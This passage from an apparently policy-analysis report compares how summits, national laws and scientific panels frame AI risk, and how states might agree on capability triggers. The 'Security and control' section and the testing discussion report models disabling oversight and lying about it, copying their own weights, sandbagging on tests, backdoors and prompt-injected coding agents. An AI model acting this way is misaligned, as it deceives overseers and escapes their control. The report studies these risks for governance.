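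The size of a group also doesn't predict whether it will agree on the environment, because one reluctant power in a small group can narrow a text more than dozens of extra members would. At least 58 countries in Paris made sustainable AI a priority. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the seven G7 countries struggled with the subject in May 2026 because the United States objected, and that their ministers mentioned only energy consumption in the final text.

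The host's choice of subject and the presence of particular governments therefore seem to matter more than the number of delegations, though there are too few texts to separate these influences with much confidence. Later texts may not treat the subjects separately. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, opens with a shared responsibility to build AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

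### The same words in domestic rules

Governments reveal more about their priorities in their own rules and plans than in summit and UN texts. The EU and South Korea have binding AI laws. China sets out risks from advanced AI in a guidance framework, and the United States does so in a policy plan, though China also has binding rules on generative AI and some American states have their own AI laws.

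European lawmakers borrowed some of their vocabulary from the summits. A recital in the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" almost word for word. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four risks for developers who sign it to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

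Chinese and American officials name some of the same dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists AI help with weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks among its risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs officials to evaluate frontier models for both. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks, but does not list the threats they should look for.

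China and the United States disagree about what counts as "misuse" when the term extends to speech. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, and a Chinese technical standard that lists 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Under the American plan, officials are to check Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. China would therefore treat a filter that blocks criticism of the party as a legal safeguard, while the United States would treat it as evidence of a defect. The two governments could sign a clause against "harmful content" and still expect opposite things from the same developer.

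"Security" is just as ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use one term for a chatbot's bad advice, a stolen model and a threat to the state. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower meaning when it requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, and the hardware they run on, against cyberattacks. American officials use the word for that protection and also for hidden weaknesses that a foreign developer might build into its models. If a treaty required each side to report "security incidents", the United States could report Chinese software that was working as its developers intended.

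The Chinese framework is more explicit about loss of control than the American federal plan. It describes a future risk that AI systems will acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The American plan funds research on controlling AI, but mainly because armed forces and other users cannot rely on unpredictable systems. California's legislators went further in 2025. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The definition excludes smaller escapes, which Borea would regard as early warnings.

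Officials agree most when they describe a specific act rather than a category. Their laws may define a general word such as "misuse" differently, but European, American and Chinese officials can all recognise a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. The Seoul ministers worded their clause on weapons in roughly this way.

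## How scientific panels record agreement and disagreement

Experts who write a scientific assessment are supposed to state disagreements openly, whereas diplomats can end an argument about AI by choosing a word that each government reads in its own way. The best-developed methods for stating disagreements come from climate science. People have often compared the UN's AI panel to its climate counterpart, according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), though the two work quite differently.

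### How the climate panel reaches a common text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988 and does no original research. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, a bureau chooses the authors, and the authors assess published studies in chapters. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and governments join them in commenting on the second. The authors then condense the chapters into a Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until no delegate objects to any sentence.

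The authors attend this session and can reject a change that their chapters do not support. A government can therefore soften or remove a finding, but can't easily add one the scientists consider false. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording. If governments cannot agree on part of the summary, the rules let them explain their different views and put them on record.

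The authors also need to write sentences that scientists with different views can all accept as accurate. Since 2010 they have followed shared guidance that uses two scales. The first, confidence, describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels from very low to very high. The second, likelihood, is a probability, which authors normally give only when the evidence is good enough to support a number.

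| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One finding in the 2021 assessment, slightly simplified, is that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C eventually (high confidence). "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so there may be up to a one in three chance that the true figure is outside that range. "High confidence" describes the basis for the range. Temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds and other processes all pointed to similar values. A scientist whose best estimate is 4.5°C can accept the finding without changing her mind, because it allows for a true figure above 4°C.

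The panel also gave a wider range, 2 to 5°C, which it considered very likely. It had high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end, so it was surer that the warming would exceed 2°C than that it would stay below 5°C. In its previous assessment, in 2013, the panel published only a range and explained in a footnote that it had not been able to agree on a best estimate.

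Readers often ignore the definitions. In experiments that Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people who read the panel's sentences took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

### What governments remove and what consensus leaves out

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this line-by-line approval the climate panel's "sharpest independence problem". The best-known example is from Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. He said they had struck out anything that made any one government uncomfortable. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by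 income, a sensitive issue in negotiations over who should cut emissions.

The full report kept the material that delegates had cut from the summary. In 2016, Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries and found that approval generally made the text longer. Supporters of the procedure argue that a government that has debated every sentence will find it harder to dismiss the summary later.

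Scientists may also understate dangers without any pressure from governments. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they value restraint and fear being called alarmist. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because there was no basis in published research for estimating them. The IPCC stated this omission, but anyone who remembered only the numbers would have missed it.

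The 2021 assessment handled the problem better. It gave a likely sea-level rise of up to about one metre under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence. Other errors have overstated the danger. Another volume from 2007 wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

A finding that every expert accepts can hide an extreme view. For example, forty experts might estimate the probability that a certain AI disaster will happen within ten years, with thirty saying 1% and ten saying 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 5.75%. If they want one word from the IPCC's scale that everyone can accept, they have to choose "unlikely", which covers anything up to 33%. A government that saw only these summaries would not learn that a quarter of the experts think the disaster is twenty times as likely as the others do.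 If the disaster would cost a trillion dollars, the majority's estimate implies an expected loss of $10 billion and the minority's a loss of $200 billion. All forty experts could still sign a statement that described this split.

### Who controls the two AI assessments

Neither of the two international AI assessments goes through line-by-line approval. According to the UK government (2025), Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Bengio to produce the *International AI Safety Report* and agreed to provide its secretariat until the participating countries found it a permanent home. Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers. Government-nominated advisers give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it.

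Writers for the series should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may include dissenting views, under the principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). If the advisers cannot reach consensus, the chair makes the final decision under the UK government's procedures.

The UN panel's 40 members first met in March 2026 and finished their report in three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. UN staff helped draft and edit it. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), the members claim "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that agreement was not unanimous. They add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

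| | Climate panel | *International AI Safety Report* | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Governments nominate authors; a bureau selects them | Britain commissioned the chair; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes? | Scientists, unpaid by the panel | A writing team under the chair | The 40 members, with help from UN staff |
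| Who can veto? | Any government can block wording in the summary; authors can reject unsupported changes | No government; the chair settles disputes | The preliminary report gives no rule |
| How does dissent appear? | Ranges, confidence levels and recorded objections | Opposing views in the text; dissenting notes are possible | A general disclaimer and a few contrasting findings |

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second *International AI Safety Report* but would not support the final version. The list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, whose Commerce Department had appeared in the first edition. The department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision.

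The refusal matters less than it would at the climate panel, because supporting the report does not commit a government to its findings. American expertise was also well represented, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But American officials who dislike a finding can now say that their government had no part in the report.

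Other designs would give governments a limited role. Before the UN created its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A footnote lets an objector record its view without deleting anyone else's.

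Members of the UN panel follow their mandate and make no formal policy recommendations, but they come close. They write that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. A government that opposes a larger UN role could reasonably regard the comment about the platform as advice.

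### What the two reports say about misuse

Both groups of experts agree that people already misuse AI, and both have trouble measuring how much difference it makes. According to Bengio and colleagues, harms such as fraud, blackmail and intimate deepfakes are well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

The limits of the evidence are clearest for biological weapons. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This does not show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. To test this, researchers run uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one, by Anthropic, found that the model helped substantially. The earlier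 studies had few participants and tested models that were soon outdated.

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, because helping a volunteer make one could break national security laws or the treaties against these weapons. They therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those decisions do not prove that the models were dangerous. Members of the United Nations panel believe that AI is lowering the expertise needed for attacks with these weapons, but they list the extent of the risk among the questions they cannot yet answer confidently.

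There is more evidence on cyberattacks, though much of it concerns what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in their operations. But they concluded that AI probably played a secondary role in an 87% annual rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, and in similar figures for data theft. Better detection can also make attacks appear to increase.

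Members of the UN panel had newer evidence. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. With help from advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker could have used the same discoveries to break in, so a rise in ability does not determine who benefits. Bengio and colleagues do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the UN panel's members think the answer depends partly on how widely defenders adopt AI.

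### Security and control

An attacker can also target the AI system itself. Members of the United Nations panel cite research in which attackers hid instructions in documentation and code that AI coding agents would read. The agents then ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Tampering during a model's development is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues explain that an intruder or insider could train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and so secretly influence everyone who relies on it. Researchers have produced simple versions in experiments, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice. Some experts expect such tampering to become more dangerous and harder to detect as models become more capable, while others think security measures will be enough.

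The reports differ most on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts consider it implausible and others think it could lead to human extinction. They trace the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. A government that doubts only that companies will give AI agents access to power grids, for example, can regulate access without settling the other questions.

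The cited experiments are worrying but limited. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In another experiment, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. Yet models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

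That conclusion applies to the systems of 2025, because it is based on evidence published before December of that year. Both reports appeared before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Members of the UN panel are more worried about loss of control and record less disagreement about it. They write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that current oversight methods cannot adequately manage the risk. They do not mention experts who find loss of control implausible, and they do not include it in their examples of evidence gaps.

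The UN panel explains why forecasters disagree about economic growth much better than it explains why computer scientists disagree about control of AI. It presents forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly all work. It also cites a survey in which experts disagreed mainly about how economies would absorb advanced AI, and much less about how far the technology would advance.

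The two reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two groups with different leaders and sources had reached the same findings. Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the first and members of the second. The UN panel also cites the earlier report for several of its points.

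### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel's members took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the earlier report. AI changes faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act early may therefore adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove, while governments that wait for proof may act only after serious harm.

Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem. The IPCC's assessments of the physical science in 2013 and 2021 were eight years apart, and most of the first was still useful when the second appeared. An AI assessment on that schedule would be out of date well before the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* published two interim updates between its first two editions, and the UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports. But a panel that finishes in three months has little time for outside review or for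 finding out exactly where its members disagree.

Bengio and colleagues describe several scenarios for AI progress to 2030 instead of making a single prediction. The scenarios show uncertainty that an average would hide, but a government still has to decide which ones to prepare for.

People who want new rules and people who want to wait can both appeal to the dilemma, so it does not settle whether a government should act. Describing it is more useful when a panel also specifies what evidence is missing and how to obtain it. Bengio and colleagues do this for biological risk by identifying the weaknesses of past uplift studies and noting that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has funded another study. A government could pay for larger studies without first deciding how dangerous the models are.

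### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" on AI's effects when he recommended its members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University reply that the preliminary report does not show this. They ask whether states can filter the panel's text, how members decide when they disagree, and who manages conflicts of interest.

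The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which originated in technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, the conditions or the members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues fairly object that this leaves readers to take the members' independence on trust, though they stress that it is not evidence of capture. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the panel's report lists members by country without naming their employers, so readers cannot tell from the list who works for an AI company.

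They are also right about disagreement, at least on loss of control. The General Assembly asked for an independent scientific assessment. The panel describes its task as documenting consensus and disagreement, but a disclaimer that nobody endorses everything does not identify which points are disputed.

Another criticism is that the panel's members rely on developers and closely connected groups for some of their claims about what AI can do, even though they warn that developers design many of the safety tests for their own models. For example, their sources on Anthropic's Mythos model include the company's publications. There may be no alternative when only the developer has access to a model, but the members could have marked such claims, as Bengio and colleagues do by putting an asterisk beside some of their references.

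Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the panel covers existing harms and inequalities in much less depth than frontier AI and catastrophic risk. Most of the report's main sections deal with other subjects, including unequal access, languages, work, human rights and children. The panel's members also write that "most instruments needed already exist", which partly answers the complaint that they undervalue existing regulation. However, they do not explain how they chose and ranked their topics.

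The preliminary report partly answers the main charge. As UN experts on mission, members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel claims full discretion over the content, and its editorial staff answer to it on matters of substance. These rules address outside pressure but do not show how members resolve disputes among themselves.

Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method and records of its deliberations, describe minority positions, and use calibrated language to express confidence. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy role. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so these objections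 do not come from people who wanted it to fail. Donors do not necessarily control the work they fund. The Omidyar Network, for example, has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.

### Shared beliefs or shared words

Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a shared basis of evidence if it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas offered a theory of how such evidence could change policy through "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials facing a problem they don't understand turn to these experts, who help them see what is at stake and where their country's interests lie. Some of the experts then take government posts and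 keep pressing for the policy from inside.

Haas developed the theory partly by studying a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which governments adopted in 1975 despite the hostility between Israel and several Arab states. He found that countries supported stronger measures as ecologists and marine scientists gained influence in their governments. Algeria at first suspected that environmental rules would hold back its industry, but later supported the plan. The UN also provided equipment and training to laboratories around the sea, so scientific argument was not the only influence. Haas also applied the theory to the ozone agreements.

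AI researchers only partly fit Haas's description. Many of them share an account of the danger from cyberattacks and can test a model's abilities. But they disagree about what could cause loss of control, what a laboratory experiment can prove about it, and whether governments should slow development. If Haas is right, scientists are likely to have more influence on measures against misuse than on policies that depend on AI's long-term trajectory.

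Climate diplomacy suggests that a government can approve a finding without accepting it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C line by line. The United States declared that approval did not imply its endorsement of the specific findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, all of which had approved the summary, stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

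The AI reports have had similarly uneven effects. In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month he helped India host the New Delhi summit, whose declaration mentions neither safety nor risk, so any effect the report had on his views did not carry over to that text.

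The UN panel wrote in its report that AI capacity "is not about access alone". Within weeks, the co-chairs of the UN Dialogue in Geneva called for capacity, "not access alone". Both may have drawn the phrase from an older source. Governments already ranked capacity first, so the report seems more likely to have supplied words for an existing priority than to have changed what governments believe.

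Reports probably influence beliefs most in countries with little expertise of their own. Members of the United Nations panel write that most countries cannot assess the most capable models, and an official in such a country may have no better technical advice than the panel's. The United States and China can consult their own laboratories and intelligence agencies. The United States became interested in an emergency channel with China only after the alarm over Mythos, although the February report had already described AI's growing ability to find software vulnerabilities.

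## Can states act together while trajectories stay contested?

How much two governments need to agree about the future of AI depends on the measure they are considering. They can warn each other about AI incidents without agreeing on what will happen over the next ten years. Agreeing on when to slow AI development would be much harder, because each government's answer depends on how fast it expects AI to advance.

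### What each measure requires governments to believe

| Measure | What governments must both believe | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Incidents can cross borders, and an early call helps | Whether AI will become much more capable |
| Protect model weights | A stolen copy would do harm | How valuable future models will be |
| Screen models for dangerous biological or cyber capability | Which test result counts as dangerous | When a model will reach it |
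| Prepare for fast capability gains | Progress could outrun safeguards before the preparations are ready | Where progress ends |

Incident warnings require the least agreement, because serious incidents are already happening. The two governments still need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, or one will fail to report events that the other expected to hear about.

Protecting weights also makes sense on almost any forecast, so Alta and Borea could both accept it. Forecasts still affect how much protection governments will pay for, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out a gang. But agreeing easily to protect weights does not guarantee action. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary promises, which found that the companies had done the most on marking AI-generated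 content and the least on securing weights.

Both measures are mostly what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately. Screening requires more joint work because governments have to agree on tests, which companies have not managed among themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI defines its "High" level by what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the extra harm that would result, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

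Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm per year, which is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model increases the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The added harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. It might be a tenth as large if only vetted customers can use the model, or twice as large if the developer publishes the weights.

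With a common unit, governments could compare thresholds that companies have written in different terms, but the inputs are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrations, and they rely on an estimate of global cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, so an agreed cyber test is the more realistic place to start.

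Fast capability gains are the hardest case. Governments can prepare by training evaluators, building tools for slowing development and giving officials emergency powers, but how much of this is worth doing depends on how soon they might need it.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Even measurements of past progress differ. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March cut the estimated lengths for recent models by up to 20%. A chart in the United Nations panel's report, also using METR's data, shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 to 4.6 months in October 2024.

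These differences in doubling time compound quickly. Suppose an agent can now complete a task that takes a person one hour. If the length of task it can complete doubled every seven months, it could complete tasks of about 11 hours after two years. If it doubled every 4.6 months, that would be about 37 hours, roughly a working week. If it doubled every 89 days, it would be almost 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

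Nobody knows whether any of these trends will continue. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and consider all of them plausible:

- **Progress stalls.** Systems quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960.
- **Progress slows.** Systems are useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors, but they struggle to learn new skills.
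- **Progress continues.** Systems complete many professional tasks that take a person a month, with people giving only high-level directions.
- **Progress accelerates.** Systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own strategies. Here the comparison is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

Bengio and colleagues find little expert consensus on which of these is most likely. One reason is uncertainty about how much AI will speed up AI research. In a pilot study they cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction.

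Forecasts of human-level AI are even further apart. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

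These forecasts are for different events. The institute's definition is especially demanding, because a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). The latest dates therefore deserve some scepticism, but the other forecasts are still years apart.

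### Two kinds of uncertainty in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people can cooperate to prevent a disaster that they don't fully understand. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups play a game about dangerous climate change. Players cooperated well when they knew how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe, even if they were unsure how much the catastrophe would cost them. When they didn't know how much they had to contribute, cooperation collapsed.

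*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause this. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges of their own.

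When the threshold is exactly 150, each player's equal share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute their shares saves €5.25 but loses €15, so contributing is better. It is still better if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because even €10 is more than the player could save. Uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe therefore need not weaken cooperation.

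When the threshold is uncertain, a player's best choice depends on how wide the range of possible values is. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 145 and 155, and the group is on course for 155. A player who keeps one expensive chip saves €0.95 but raises the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so contributing is still better. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is on course for 160, keeping a chip raises the chance by only five points. The expected loss is then €0.75, so the player does better to keep the chip. The others can reason in the same way, and the group's total falls. With these payoffs, the theory predicts that cooperation can survive only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips (€15 divided by €0.95).

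| Threshold | Expected loss from keeping one expensive chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

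The results changed sharply between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. Players in the last three rows still contributed, mostly the cheap chips, but never enough to be safe. They were also less likely to keep their pledges as the range widened.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information can still help a group that starts out badly informed. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

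The vaguer warning did not significantly raise contributions, but the more precise one raised the average total to $124, from about $101 in groups that got no warning. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant. A late warning can therefore get people to do more if it is precise, but it may not be enough to keep them safe.

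### What carries over to AI

The experiments support one part of the case for partial agreement, which is that governments don't need to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be before they can cooperate to prevent it. They have more trouble cooperating when they don't know which capability, or how much of it, would be dangerous. Research into which capabilities are dangerous, and at what level, may therefore help diplomacy more than research into how many people a disaster could harm.

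This has a limit, because everyone in the game had the same information about the loss, while governments hold different beliefs about AI. The point at which cooperation collapses depends on the size of the loss. With a range of 100 chips, a loss of €95 or more would have made it worthwhile to contribute. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction may conclude that restraint is worthwhile even though nobody knows where the threshold is. A government that expects a much smaller loss, equivalent to €15 in the game, will not conclude this.

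The game differs from AI competition in other ways too. Chips add up, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less, but if a single developer builds an uncontrollable system, the others' restraint does not undo that. No player gained an advantage over the rest when the group crossed the threshold, whereas a government that races may hope to gain one, as in the two-player game between racing and holding back. The students also knew the exact range and the odds within it, which AI researchers do not. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that studies disagree on whether groups do worse when they don't know the odds.

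A more encouraging difference is that governments can choose the AI capability level at which their promises take effect, whereas nature sets climate thresholds. They can make that threshold as precise as their tests allow, even if the real danger begins at a different capability level.

### Agreeing on a trigger instead of a date

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed. It lets governments that disagree about when something will happen agree on what to do if it does. Alta, which expects progress to level off, and Borea, which fears losing control of AI within ten years, could use one for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues describe a simulated company network on which researchers test whether AI agents can complete an attack in 32 steps. An agreement based on such a test might work as follows:

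1. Before a company uses a new frontier model for anything but testing, it has the model attempt the simulated attack 100 times with its safeguards switched off.
2. The trigger is that the model completes all 32 steps without human help in at least 30 attempts.
3. The company tells its own government within 72 hours, and that government tells the other.
4. For the next 90 days, only vetted teams that defend computer networks may use the model, and the company protects the weights to a stricter standard.
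5. The restriction then ends if an independent tester finds that the safeguards stop the attack. Otherwise it continues for another 90 days.

Suppose the restriction would cost either country $100 million in lost business. If Alta thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its models will set off the trigger in the next three years, its expected cost from the clause is $10 million, compared with $100 million for an immediate restriction. Borea thinks the chance is 90%, so its expected cost is $90 million, but it also expects the clause to prevent a much larger loss. Alta can sign while believing that Borea is wrong, and if Alta is right, the clause will probably cost it nothing beyond the tests.

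If Borea is right, Alta has to pay the full $100 million just when its company has built an unusually valuable model, so Alta will be tempted to dispute the test. Negotiators can make a dispute harder by fixing the test's details beforehand, including the number of attempts. If the agreement required only three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would set off the trigger by luck about a third of the time. With 30 successes required in 100 attempts, this would happen in about one in a hundred tests.

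More attempts do not help if the model performs badly on purpose. Members of the United Nations panel warn that some models may recognise when someone is testing them, and could hide dangerous abilities whether or not a person told them to. A government that wanted to avoid the trigger could exploit this. Independent testers would need enough access to look for deliberate underperformance, perhaps including access to the model's internal workings.

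Even a precise trigger lacks the automatic penalty that made the laboratory threshold effective. When a group in the game fell short, everyone lost money. A company that ignores an agreed trigger may face no consequences for months, or ever. Other parties have to impose the penalty, as Barrett and Dannenberg conclude for cases when fear of the threshold is not enough.

An agreement also needs conditions for lifting its restrictions, because a country may refuse a temporary restriction if it fears the restriction will become permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes conditions for relaxing a much more ambitious agreement, between the NATO countries and China, and grades them against a set of criteria. The fifth clause in the example is a simple condition of this kind. Without it, Alta might worry that Borea would always find a reason to keep the restriction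 in place.

### The Seoul commitments as a trial

Companies have already tried this approach. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies began to sign voluntary commitments, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, including three Chinese companies. The signatories promised to assess their models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and publish what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

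By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese companies. Among 12 published policies that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, according to Anterola and colleagues. The commitments therefore led many companies to publish a policy, but some left out these central elements.

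Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found many promises too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Outsiders often cannot check the clearer promises either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviews, which Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had by then promised to commission.

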